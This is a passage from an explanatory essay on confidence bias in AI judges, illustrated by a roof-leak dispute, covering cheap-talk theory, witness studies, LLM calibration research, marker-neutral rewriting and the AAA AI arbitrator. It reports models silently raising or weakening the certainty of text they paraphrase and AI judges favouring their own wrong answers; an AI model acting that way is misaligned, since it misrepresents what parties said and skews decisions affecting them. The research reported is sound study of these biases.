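If the judge trusts both parties' markers equally, the homeowner never has a better than even chance of winning, because the contractor always sounds at least as sure. The contractor wins 72.5% of all cases despite being right in only half of them. A judge that ignores markers is fair to both sides but less accurate, because it doesn't use the information in the homeowner's hedges.

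An honest party can lose despite strong exhibits. Suppose the exhibits make the homeowner's claim 80% likely, but the homeowner writes "I think". A judge that gives this hedge its proper weight lowers the probability to 53% and still finds for the homeowner. If the judge also gives weight to the contractor's "definitely", which carries no information, the probability falls to 30% and the contractor wins.

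The judge that trusts only the homeowner does best, but it has to know who is honest. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) studied how people handle this problem. In the first experiment, 184 participants estimated strangers' weights from photographs with help from a fictional adviser, who was either accurate or inaccurate and stated either high or low confidence. Participants learned the true weights during the first five rounds, and they gave low credibility ratings to advisers who had been confident and wrong. A second experiment made this feedback unavailable or costly. Confident advisers were then more persuasive whether or not they were accurate, and participants were less interested in buying their performance records. A judge has no such record for most homeowners, because they appear before it only once.

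The parties are also unlikely to stay honest if the judge trusts everyone. The homeowner would win 50% of cases instead of 27.5% by writing "definitely" every time. Once both parties do this, the markers carry no information and the judge's accuracy falls to 50%.

### Cheap talk

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. The word "unquestionably" fits this description. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which a sender who knows more than the receiver sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Free messages can still be informative, but the sender reports only a rough range in which the truth lies. Communication can be more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike.

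The judge's task is to reach the correct verdict, but each party wants to win, so their aims conflict when the party is wrong. If "definitely" persuaded the judge, a contractor who was wrong would gain as much from writing it as one who was right, and could write it just as easily. This is a strong objection to trusting boosters in a dispute, provided the parties are strategic and face no consequence for misplaced certainty.

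The objection has less force against hedges. A party that writes "I think" weakens its own case, so a party that cared only about winning would avoid it. A hedge may therefore be evidence against the hedged claim and a reason to believe the party's other claims. This evidence is weak, because people may also hedge out of politeness or professional habit.

Comparisons can also be credible. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, considers an expert whose preferences do not depend on the truth, such as a seller who wants a sale whatever the quality of the goods. It finds that such an expert can always make credible comparative statements, because exaggerating one point means playing down another, which leaves less to gain from lying. A homeowner might write, "I am surer that the flashing was loose than that the leak ruined the carpet." A judge that ignored every marker of certainty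 would lose this ranking, even though using it does not require comparing the homeowner's style with the contractor's.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Genuine exhibits fit these disclosure models better than markers do. The homeowner can leave out a genuine photograph but cannot make it show a gap that isn't there. An evidential falls somewhere between a booster and an exhibit, because the contractor can invent "the inspector told me" but the judge can ask the inspector.

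### Differences in style

Experimental research on witnesses supports the premise about style. In *Memory accuracy, suggestibility and credibility in investigative interviews* (Raver, Lindholm and colleagues, 2023), 121 Swedish speakers watched a film of a stabbing and described it, half in Swedish and half in English. The two groups were about equally accurate, averaging 36.9 correct and 7.6 incorrect details in Swedish and 35.5 and 7.4 in English. But the English group rated its confidence in individual details lower, at 83.5% compared with 87.1% for the Swedish group.

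Another 202 native Swedish speakers each watched one of these interviews and rated the witness's credibility on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.85 for witnesses who spoke Swedish and 4.51 for those who spoke English. English was a foreign language for the raters too, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a homeowner who writes in a second language could face a similar disadvantage.

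In the same study, witnesses in both groups were more confident about correct details than incorrect ones, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in the size of this gap. So despite the differences in style, confidence helped separate a witness's correct memories from their incorrect ones, though it was misleading for comparing speakers of different languages. This gives a judge reason to be more cautious about comparing the homeowner's "I think" with the contractor's "unquestionably" than about comparing two of the homeowner's own claims.

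### Ideal and flawed judges

An ideal judge would never benefit from losing the markers of certainty. This follows from a result in *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951). An experiment here is any source of data whose results depend on the true state of the world. If we can reproduce the results of experiment B by discarding or scrambling part of the results of experiment A, then a decision-maker can achieve any expected loss with A that they can achieve with B.

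Here A is the original file and B is the file without its markers. Anyone can produce B from A by deleting the markers, so an ideal judge can do at least as well with A. If the markers were worthless, it would ignore them. This judge would need to know how often each party attaches each marker to true and to false claims, which a real judge doesn't know. Blackwell's result also takes the data as given, but parties may change how they write when they learn how the judge treats markers.

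A judge that misreads markers of certainty may do better without them. We can adapt an example from *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) to the leak. Suppose an order to replace the flashing brings a benefit of 20 if the homeowner is right and a loss of 30 if not, while making no order brings 0. The order is worthwhile only if the homeowner's claim is more than 60% likely to be true.

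The probability starts at 50%, and a marker properly raises it to 56%, so the judge should make no order. But a judge that reads too much into the marker puts the probability at 62.5% and makes the order. The average result is then a loss:

(9/16 × 20) − (7/16 × 30) ≈ −1.9

Without the marker, the judge would have made no order and lost nothing.

A judge that is unsure how far to trust a marker is safer giving it too little weight than too much. Whitmeyer cites earlier proofs that people who underreact to information, by moving only part of the way from their starting belief to the correct one, never do worse on average than they would with no information. If people overreact, their expected loss can be arbitrarily large, depending on the decision.

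But even an underreacting judge can do worse with more detailed information. In another of Whitmeyer's examples, the decision-maker moves only halfway toward the correct probability. A signal that should raise the estimate to 75% raises it to 62.5%, which is still enough to justify acting. A finer signal splits those cases into two groups, with correct probabilities of 62.5% and 87.5%. The decision-maker now estimates 56% for the weaker group and wrongly fails to act. By analogy, a judge that can use the difference between hedged and unhedged claims might do worse if it also distinguishes "probably" from "definitely".

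It is hard to say how much existing language-model judges overreact outside the laboratory, because the markers in experiments such as EMBER carried no information. Even a judge that had correctly learned that people hedge more when they are wrong would appear to overreact. But there is reason to doubt that models learn this. When Zhou and colleagues put markers into questions in 2023, expressions of high certainty lowered the models' accuracy by 7% compared with expressions of low certainty. They found that in one popular set of training data, markers of uncertainty were associated with answers and markers of certainty with questions. The models may have been imitating that pattern instead of assessing how reliable a speaker was.

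### Four kinds of information in a marker

The Bayesian example treats a marker as a sign of how strongly the speaker believes a claim. Qualifying words can also give a claim's source, limit its scope or make a partial concession. In the leak dispute, removing them carelessly could turn four different statements into the same bare assertion.

| Information | What the homeowner writes | What remains |
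|---|---|---|
| Degree of belief | I think the flashing was loose. | The flashing was loose. |
| Source | The inspector told me the flashing was loose. | The flashing was loose. |
| Scope | The flashing was loose, at least near the chimney. | The flashing was loose. |
| Partial concession | Perhaps the storm made it worse, but the flashing was loose. | The flashing was loose. |

The homeowner's "I think" can show a judge where the evidence is thin, and might prompt a request for a sharper photograph.

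When the homeowner says "the inspector told me", the judge knows whom to ask. The judge can also see that the homeowner is only repeating the inspector, so the homeowner's statement and the inspector's email are one piece of evidence. Without those words, the two look like independent conclusions.

Scope can affect the size of the award, because resealing the flashing around a chimney costs much less than replacing it across the whole roof. Strictly, "at least near the chimney" is part of the claim, like the approximators discussed earlier, but it looks enough like a hedge that a rewriter could delete it by mistake.

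A partial concession narrows the dispute. If the homeowner accepts that the storm made the damage worse, the judge may only need to decide how to divide the cost. The contractor might also concede something, as in "The flashing was perhaps not perfect, but the storm unquestionably caused the leak." Reducing that sentence to "the storm caused the leak" would remove the concession about the flashing, which is the most helpful thing the contractor wrote.

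The objection that parties can say whatever they like applies mainly to the degree of belief, which nobody can inspect. The judge can check a source or a limit on scope against the exhibits, and a concession goes against the interest of the party making it. A countermeasure that discards all four therefore removes more than is necessary to stop one party from sounding surer than the other.

### How well people's certainty tracks accuracy

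The closest evidence comes from witnesses, who usually have less at stake than the parties to a dispute. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (Mickes, Amendola and colleagues, 2026) examines showups, in which police present a single suspect to a witness soon after a crime. In a live experiment with 229 people, all 72 who said the suspect was "definitely" the person they had seen earlier were right, compared with 28 of the 35 who said "probably". The task was fairly easy, since participants had seen the person for ten seconds and waited only about five minutes.

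The researchers then examined 153 showups from police files in Denver and Hartford. Witnesses had described their confidence in their own words, which the researchers coded on a four-point scale. Nobody could be certain who was guilty, so two retired prosecutors rated the strength of the other evidence. Confidence correlated with the strength of that evidence at 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

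The researchers left out cases with middling evidence. Among the rest, the evidence against the suspect was strong in 4 of the 10 cases where the witness said something like "possibly", 35 of 36 for "probably" and 72 of 79 for "definitely". The first group is very small, but the pattern suggests a weak identification deserves caution, while "definitely" adds little to "probably". If the same held for parties to a dispute, a judge would have no good reason to believe the contractor more for changing "probably" to "unquestionably".

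Hedges predict errors in memory as well. In *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson, 2019), 22 students watched a one-minute film of a staged stabbing and answered questions about it. Hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" were more common in incorrect statements. In the fitted model, each additional hedge roughly halved the odds that a statement was correct. The reduction was about 30% after accounting for pauses, filler words and the witness's own confidence rating, so the hedges contained information that the rating did not. *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort* reports that hedges and pauses still predicted errors when witnesses recalled an event again a couple of weeks later.

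Studies disagree about whether confidence predicts accuracy. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* reports that high confidence did not predict accurate identification in children or adults. Differences in identification procedure may explain some of the disagreement. Mickes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the suspect stood beside a police officer as if in handcuffs, and witnesses were highly confident in 50% of their false identifications. The review *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* concludes that confidence is a relatively good guide to the accuracy of identifications, at least under "pristine" conditions.

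A written submission is far from pristine, because its author wants to win, has had time to rehearse the story, and can delete a spontaneous "I think" before anyone reads it. The rates of 80% and 30% in the Bayesian example may therefore overstate how informative markers of certainty are in submissions. Markers in documents that predate the dispute may be more reliable. If the homeowner texted a neighbor on the night of the storm, "I think it's coming in by the chimney," that hedge is probably more informative than the one in the submission.

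### How well language models' certainty tracks accuracy

Some parties will have a chatbot draft their submissions, so it also matters whether models use markers reliably. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. To measure a model's internal confidence in a statement, they had it answer the same question repeatedly and calculated the share of new answers that did not contradict the statement. They then averaged this share over all the sentences in which the model used a particular marker. A model could pass this test even if its "perhaps" meant something different from a person's, as long as it used the word consistently.

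The models were only partly consistent. On questions from the same set, the average for a marker differed from the model's confidence in individual sentences by 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers applied the averages from one set of questions to another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The averages for different markers were also close together, so one could usually infer little about the model's confidence from a change of marker.

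Most of the models ranked their markers in a similar order across question sets, largely because they were more confident when they did not hedge. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between question sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so whether these models hedged was more informative than which hedge they used.

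Markers were somewhat related to accuracy. For seven of the 13 models, the confidence behind a marker correlated with accuracy across the question sets at above 0.6, although for Gemini 3.1 Pro the correlation was only 0.07. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) measured accuracy more directly, as the share of answers containing a given marker that were correct. It found that models had trouble distinguishing markers and did not rank them consistently across data sets.

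Other measures also show a weak relationship. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on a test of how well the decisiveness of their wording matches their internal confidence, where 1 is a perfect match. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models tend to favor helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. It also cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

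These studies tested models on their own answers, but a chatbot that drafts the contractor's submission knows what the contractor believes only if the contractor explains it. If the contractor types "say the storm did it" and the chatbot produces "the storm unquestionably caused the leak", the word "unquestionably" may reflect neither the contractor's belief nor the model's. A judge that treated it as the contractor's own expression of certainty would be giving weight to the chatbot's choice of wording.

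## Rewriting submissions without markers

If the judge reads marker-neutral versions of both submissions instead of the originals, it doesn't have to ignore expressions of certainty it has already seen. But the parties then depend on a rewriter, which may omit or change something they said.

Two submissions are marker-neutral here if both parties sound equally certain. Deleting every marker is one way to achieve this, and using "probably" throughout both submissions is another.

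### The procedure

Rewriting the leak submissions takes six steps. The first is to split each submission into separate claims. The contractor makes one, that the storm caused the leak. The homeowner makes two, that the flashing was loose and that the inspector's photograph shows a gap. The homeowner never writes that the loose flashing let the water in. Most readers would infer it, but a rewriter that adds it strengthens the homeowner's case, so it is safer to ask the homeowner.

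Next, the rewriter finds the markers "unquestionably", "I think" and "seems to". People vary and combine such phrases, so grouping them helps. Liu and Cohan used a model to group hedges from chatbot answers. Their prompt instructed it to merge variants such as "possible" and "possibly" and to shorten "might seem to likely be possibly related" to "might seem", but to keep expressions with different levels of confidence separate.

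The rewriter then separates markers from words that belong to the claim. It must keep "may" in "the tenant may terminate", as well as "about 40 litres" and "at least near the chimney". "Seems to show a gap" is harder to classify. "Seems" is a hedge if the homeowner wrote it out of politeness, but an accurate description of the exhibit if the photograph is blurred. The rewriter can avoid having to decide by writing that the homeowner relies on the photograph to show a gap, and leaving the judge to look at it.

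The fourth step is to rewrite both submissions by the same rule and in the same layout, because layout can also bias the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found that four of five language-model judges strongly preferred text with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose with the same content. Those four scored between 0.40 and 0.76 on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing markdown. A rewriter that used bullet points only in the contractor's submission could replace a bias from expressions of certainty with a bias from formatting.

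In the fifth step, a human or automated reviewer checks each restatement against the original for claims that were dropped, added or changed. Finally, each party reads the restatement of its own submission and corrects it. A party should be able to restore a lost claim, source or concession, but not an expression of certainty such as "unquestionably". The original stays on file for later reference.

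### Word lists, paraphrases and tables

The simplest rewriter is a program that deletes every word on a list. It treats both parties alike, gives the same result every time and cannot invent a claim. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used word lists and simple rules to remove boosters, cutting them from 3.2 to 1.4 per thousand words.

But a list can't be used to separate "may" when it expresses doubt from "may" when it gives permission, and it misses any marker that isn't on it. For example, one of the same study's hedged rewrites replaced "preserving" with "seeking to preserve", which is clearly more cautious, but few lists of hedges would include "seeking to".

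A language model can use context to handle such cases, and a strict prompt can limit what it does. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) used this approach to hide whether a person or an AI had written a peer review comment. One of its prompts bans hedges and evaluative language and requires factual statements of 12 to 18 words. In the prompt's example, advice to add ablations (experiments that remove part of a system to see what it contributes) becomes "Ablation experiments are absent from the paper."

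That change suits peer review, where what matters is that an experiment is missing. In a dispute, it could remove the legal claim. Rewriting "The contractor should have sealed the joint" as "The joint is unsealed" keeps the description of the roof but drops the allegation that the contractor failed in a duty.

Free paraphrase, with an instruction such as "restate this in neutral language", lets the model choose more of the wording. The result usually reads best but is the hardest to predict, because the model may merge two claims or supply a link that the party left out. Even detailed rules don't entirely prevent such changes. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told Claude Opus 5 to leave the content alone, but in one example it changed a statement that a rewrite "should preserve" the content of a paper to one that it "preserves" it, which turned a requirement into a claim that the requirement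 was met. In a building dispute, a similar change could turn a statement that the contractor had to do something into a statement that the contractor did it.

A table avoids most of these problems because it has no place for tone:

| Party | Claim | Source given | Exhibit cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | The storm caused the leak. | None | None |
| Homeowner | The flashing was loose. | None | Inspector's photograph |
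| Homeowner | The photograph shows a gap. | Homeowner's own reading | Inspector's photograph |

The table shows that the contractor cited no evidence. The weather record is in the file, but the contractor's sentence doesn't mention it, so a rewriter that put it in the empty cell would be making the contractor's argument for them.

A table breaks up an argument. If the homeowner argues that the leak began before the wind rose, so the storm cannot have caused it, the table may keep both claims but lose the "so" that connects them. A table also needs another column for limits and concessions, such as "at least near the chimney" and "perhaps the storm made it worse", which otherwise have no place in it. Its cells still contain bare assertions, although the heading "Claim" may remind the judge that a party is only asserting them.

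### Why a bare assertion is not neutral

The main problem with deleting hedges is that it strengthens the claims. "I think the flashing was loose" becomes "The flashing was loose", which is more than the homeowner claimed. Judges tended to favor unhedged statements in the experiments on confidence bias, where hedges affected scores more consistently than boosters did. Deleting markers from both submissions therefore changes the homeowner's position a good deal and the contractor's very little.

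If both parties' submissions use the favored form, neither party gains an advantage from it. But changing the homeowner's "seems to show a gap" to "shows a gap" may overstate the evidence, and a judge that looks at a blurred photograph may conclude that the homeowner is exaggerating.

Some evidence suggests that judges penalize the removal of qualifications. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had four models revise paragraphs from computer-science papers to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The revisions contained qualifications that the original paragraphs did not support, such as statements that the results do not establish a conclusion. Another model then deleted only these qualifications. Across 144 pairs, two AI reviewers gave lower scores after the deletions, by an average of 0.82 points out of 10 overall and 1.12 for soundness. Their reviews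 included criticisms of broad claims or a missing discussion of limitations.

This seems to contradict the finding by Macharla Vasu and colleagues that hedges lower a paper's ratings, probably because the two studies changed different things. Macharla Vasu and colleagues added words like "appears" and "tends to" throughout claims that the rest of the paper supported. The other study removed statements about what the evidence could not show, and its reviewers were told to check whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph. Lost content may also explain part of the drop, since it was larger when more words were deleted. For the leak, this suggests that deleting "I think" could help the homeowner, while deleting "at least near the chimney" could do harm.

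Three rules could give both parties the same level of certainty:

| Rule | Contractor | Homeowner |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertions | The storm caused the leak. | The flashing was loose. The inspector's photograph shows a gap. |
| Attribution | The contractor states that the storm caused the leak. | The homeowner states that the flashing was loose and that the inspector's photograph shows a gap. |
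| One moderate hedge | The storm probably caused the leak. | The flashing was probably loose. The inspector's photograph probably shows a gap. |

Bare assertions are short and easy to check for equality, but they overstate what the homeowner wrote. They also put the parties' claims in the same form as established facts, so a judge that reads "The storm caused the leak" in a case file could mistake it for a finding.

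Attribution prevents that mistake. The sentence about the contractor is true whatever caused the leak. The sentence about the homeowner is still slightly too strong, because the homeowner only reported an opinion, but it overstates less than a bare assertion would. The rewriter has to use the same verb for both parties, because "explains" or "points out" implies that a claim is true, while "alleges" casts doubt on it.

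Even a verb used consistently can change how certain a claim sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From 'May' to 'Is'* that models rewriting scientific findings as news adopted phrases such as "Scientists have" and stronger verbs such as "discovered", which made the findings sound more established. "States" is plainer than "discovered", but a tester would still need to check how a judge responds to it.

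The rule of one moderate hedge has some support in existing practice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how tone affects people's trust in explanations, used words like "likely" and "suggests" for its neutral tone instead of leaving markers out. Models can also add the hedges. A prompt in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) gives a model a target confidence level and a list of hedges, and instructs it to add suitable ones to a sentence without changing any factual claim.

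In a dispute, though, adding "probably" to the contractor's statement attributes a doubt to the contractor that he or she never expressed. The word also overlaps with the question the judge has to answer, since many civil cases are decided by which account is more likely. If the rule covered every sentence, it would also cast doubt on facts that nobody disputes, such as the date of the storm.

Llama-3-8B switched many of its verdicts on EMBER's pairs when both texts had hedges, so the level of certainty chosen for both texts can affect the verdict, at least with a small, old model.

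Attribution looks like the best default of the three because it misrepresents the parties least and distinguishes their claims from facts. It works only if the restatement also keeps each claim's source, scope and concessions.

### Qualifiers that models drop or add

A language model that rewrites submissions may change their level of certainty without being told to. An early warning came from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), who compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They looked for three kinds of broadening: dropping a quantity, so that a result about some people becomes one about people in general; changing a result from the past tense to the present; and turning a description into a recommendation.

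Of 200 original abstracts, 54% contained at least one such broad conclusion. Of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of them, 70.5% did under a simple prompt and 75.5% did under a prompt that told the model to avoid inaccuracies. Across the models that received both prompts, asking for accuracy made broad conclusions significantly more likely. Claude models broadened conclusions least. In a separate comparison using medical articles, the odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for human experts.

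Peters and Chin-Yee measured the scope of claims, not hedges, but scope also matters in a dispute. If the homeowner writes "Water came in at the chimney on the night of the storm," a summary might read "The roof leaks at the chimney." The summary describes a lasting defect instead of a single event, which could change what the contractor has to repair.

Belem and colleagues measured expressed certainty directly. Five models paraphrased 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports, with no instruction to change the tone. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared each paraphrase with its source, without being told which was which, and picked the one that sounded more certain.

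| Model | Scientific paraphrases with changed certainty | Radiology paraphrases with changed certainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.3% |

Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Four of the five raised it in 50% to 75% of scientific sentences that originally expressed low certainty, but lowered it in only 20% to 50% of those that originally expressed high certainty.

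If the same pattern holds for submissions, a paraphrase would often raise the homeowner's "I think" toward the contractor's level of certainty. This would happen in only some sentences, so the result might look neutral while a homeowner whose hedges survived was still at a disadvantage. Nobody would have chosen the level of certainty each side ended up with.

The radiology figures may be the better guide for a dispute. Belem and colleagues suggest that models change certainty less in radiology because the reports describe a particular patient, whereas a general scientific claim may resemble something the model saw in training. A claim about one roof is more like a radiology report in this respect. This is a guess, though, because they tested no legal text.

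Repeated rewriting makes the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own output, the share of radiology sentences that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. A submission could easily go through several rounds if a chatbot drafts it, a rewriter neutralizes it and a summarizer shortens it for the judge.

Better prompts help only partly. Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty. These cut the share of scientific paraphrases with changed certainty from an average of 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases became about equally common, which removed the overall bias but left many individual sentences wrong. Even if these errors balance out across cases, they can still affect a party in a single case.

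Larger models did not solve the problem either. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of the radiology sentences, not much less than the smaller Haiku. The evidence is mixed on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is. In the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, a temperature of 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with 0.7, but in the study by Belem and colleagues, the least random setting increased distortion.

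Hedges may also be getting rarer in published writing. *SciZoom* (2026) found that the frequency of a set of common hedges in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words after chatbots became widespread. This fits the idea that chatbots remove cautious wording from text, but a comparison over time cannot prove it.

A rewriter can also err in the opposite direction, by weakening claims. Liao and colleagues asked models to revise a paragraph so that it would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the authors' claims and withdrew 7.9%. In a longer experiment, models reviewed a text before revising it, and one revision replaced the claim that a network "has better stability properties" with an explicit statement that the text does not claim this.

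When asked only to polish a submission, none of the 12 models produced a version with more unsupported qualifications than the original. Compared with polishing, GPT-6 Astra added far more when asked to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants, and more still when asked to prepare the submission for review.

That request makes the rewriter weigh the evidence, which is the judge's task. A rewriter that thought the photograph was weak could tone down the homeowner's claim before the judge saw it. The prompt should therefore cover wording only. Annotators who checked GPT-6 Astra's withdrawals against the full papers found many of them justified, but a party could still object if the rewriter had decided the case without anyone noticing.

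### What automatic checks can detect

Rewriters make mistakes, so a person or program has to compare the restatement with the original. In a large system, it will often be a program. Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran several such checks on their rewritten papers. The first used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The researchers split each paper into passages, found the closest match for each one in the other version, and averaged the similarity scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

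They also used AlignScore, a model that estimates whether one text is factually consistent with another, and averaged its scores in both directions. They repeated this after removing hedges and boosters from the texts. They used the stripped papers only for measurement and did not have an AI reviewer rate them.

| Rewrite | Embedding similarity | AlignScore | AlignScore without hedges and boosters | Identical sentences |
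|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.999 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 80.2% |
| Hedged | 0.998 | 0.895 | 0.935 | 71.9% |
| Native English | 0.997 | 0.963 | 0.960 | 57.1% |
| Non-native English | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 66.9% |

Embedding similarity was close to 1 for every rewrite, so it barely reflected the difference between confident and hedged writing, even though that difference changed many of Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions. The native-English versions had the lowest similarity, yet no reviewer significantly preferred them to the non-native ones. A score near 1 therefore means that the topic and most of the wording have survived, but not that a judge will treat the two texts alike. An average over a long document can also hide the loss of a single concession.

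AlignScore was more sensitive. It gave the hedged papers 0.895, well below the others, and 0.935 once the markers were removed. More than half of the gap between the hedged and confident versions therefore came from the markers. The rest might come from cautious phrases that the word list missed, such as "seeking to", or from real changes of content, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

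A single check is not enough to verify a neutral rewrite. A successful rewrite removes hedges, so a check that is sensitive to hedges will mark it down, while one that ignores them will not detect that "I think" has become a firm claim. It is better to use two checks. To test whether the content survived, a program can strip the certainty markers from both the original and the rewrite, then compare them. To test whether the parties now sound equally sure, it should compare their two rewrites with each other, because each rewrite is supposed to differ from its original in certainty.

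Certainty is still difficult to measure. Belem and colleagues found that older automatic estimators, which score one text at a time, rated nearly everything as highly certain and missed shifts in certainty that the researchers had introduced deliberately. Comparing two texts directly worked better. GPT-5.4 mini's judgments correlated with the average human view at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual annotator. But the annotators agreed only weakly with one another, so there is often no clear fact about which of two sentences sounds surer. Belem and colleagues validated the comparison only for pairs that express the same underlying claim, and the contractor's and homeowner's sentences express different claims.

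A list of claims is more useful than a single score for checking content. Liao and colleagues had a model list every claim in a paragraph and mark each as kept, strengthened, weakened, narrowed, withdrawn or dropped in the revision. In the leak dispute, the list would show that "perhaps the storm made it worse" had disappeared, which an average would not. The labels are not fully reliable, since different models often disagreed about which claims a revision had withdrawn, but a person can check a short list quickly.

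A tester can also check the rewriter without using the judge. The tester writes the homeowner's submission twice, once with "I think" and once with "unquestionably", and puts both versions through the rewriter. If the two restatements are identical, the markers cannot affect the judge's decision because the judge never receives them. Any difference between the restatements shows how much of the original tone remains. The check on content is still necessary because this test only compares the restatements with each other, and a rewriter that returned no text would pass it.

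### Tests of rewriting before judging

No published experiment appears to have measured how confidence bias changes when two opposing submissions are rewritten without certainty markers before a judge reads them. Soumik compared nine strategies, including rubrics, step-by-step reasoning, panels of judges and swapping the order of the texts, but none of them involves rewriting the texts.

The closest test concerns a different bias, the tendency of models to prefer their own answers. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had models answer questions about long passages and then judge their own answers against those of other models. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. If a judge favors its own style, disguising that style should reduce the bias.

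Judges chose the correct answer more often after a separate model disguised the judge's own answer by replacing two words with synonyms. Mistral Small's accuracy, for example, rose from 26.8% to 33.5% in these cases. Human raters found no difference in quality between the original and altered answers.

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer. They expected a further improvement, but the judges preferred their own wrong answers more than before. Their explanation is that once the style was the same, the judges chose the answer they agreed with.

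Something similar could happen in the leak dispute. If both submissions sound alike and the exhibits are unclear, the judge may fall back on a general belief about roofs, such as that most leaks come from bad flashing. The homeowner would then win because of that belief, and a test of markers alone would show that the bias had gone. The experiment is also a reason to use different models for rewriting and judging, although it did not compare this with using one model for both. Mahbub and Feng changed only one of the two answers each time, so their experiment does not show what happens when a rewriter changes both.

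Another approach leaves the text unchanged and tells the judge what style it is written in. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a helper model to label a research proposal's style and estimate how far it departed from neutral writing. The helper passed both results to the judge with advice on avoiding bias. The researchers tested this on 600 proposals in 15 versions, including verbose, grandiose and overconfident ones. Their measure of how much style affected the scores fell only slightly, from 0.566 to 0.501, but the judge preferred a plainly written strong proposal to a weak one in persuasive language 89.9% of the time, up from 55.4%.

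Ji and colleagues point out that a judge that gave every proposal nearly the same score would look free of style bias but be useless. A neutral rewriter could cause the same failure by making two submissions so similar that the judge cannot choose between them. The crossed test described earlier would show this as a fall in average accuracy.

### The AAA's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* is the closest working example of restating submissions and letting the parties correct them. The parties submit position statements, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarizes the law and each party's claims and exhibits, and the parties confirm or edit the summaries. The system then produces a timeline and summaries of the case, the parties' positions and the key issues, and the parties can comment on these for the human arbitrator.

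After that, the parties no longer see the system's work. The system summarizes the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, analyzes those issues and drafts an award. The arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis, then revises the draft as needed and issues the final award.

The parties review the AI's summary for accuracy. When the service opened in November 2025, AAA-ICDR described them as the first level of human oversight, validating the AI's understanding of their submissions. AAA-ICDR does not mention removing expressions of certainty or giving both parties the same tone in either the announcement or its description of the service. A summary could report that the contractor is "certain" and the homeowner "believes", and both parties could approve it as correct.

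Still, the review could catch some of the model's errors. If the summary turned "I think the flashing was loose" into "The flashing was loose", the homeowner could change it back. Evidence from medicine suggests that people make such corrections. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) studied clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes. In the passages they replaced, clinicians removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381. They added hedges to 4,803 passages that had none and removed every hedge from 3,135, although most of the passages had no hedge in either version.

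Parties to a dispute have different incentives from clinicians. The homeowner might prefer the stronger version and leave the error uncorrected. The contractor might strike out a concession, such as "the flashing was perhaps not perfect", and call it a summarizing error. Somebody therefore needs to check corrections against the original submission. Only the arbitrator can catch a qualifier that disappears later, in the analysis or the draft award, and the results on repeated paraphrasing suggest that this is a real risk.

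The service still handles only construction cases with two parties and no hearing, and both parties must agree to use it. AAA-ICDR plans to extend it to other industries and higher-value claims. The American Arbitration Association also offers a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same system to model how an arbitrator might decide a case before anyone files it. The simulator's results are not binding.

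Early results show cases finishing 20% to 25% faster and costing at least 35% less. The association's published figures do not cover how accurate the summaries are, how often parties change them, or whether a party's tone affects the award.

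## Instructing the judge to disregard tone

Telling the judge to disregard tone takes only a few extra sentences in its prompt. The submissions stay as the parties wrote them, so there is no risk of a rewriter dropping a concession. But the judge still reads "unquestionably" and "I think", so the instruction works only to the extent that the judge follows it.

### Three forms of instruction

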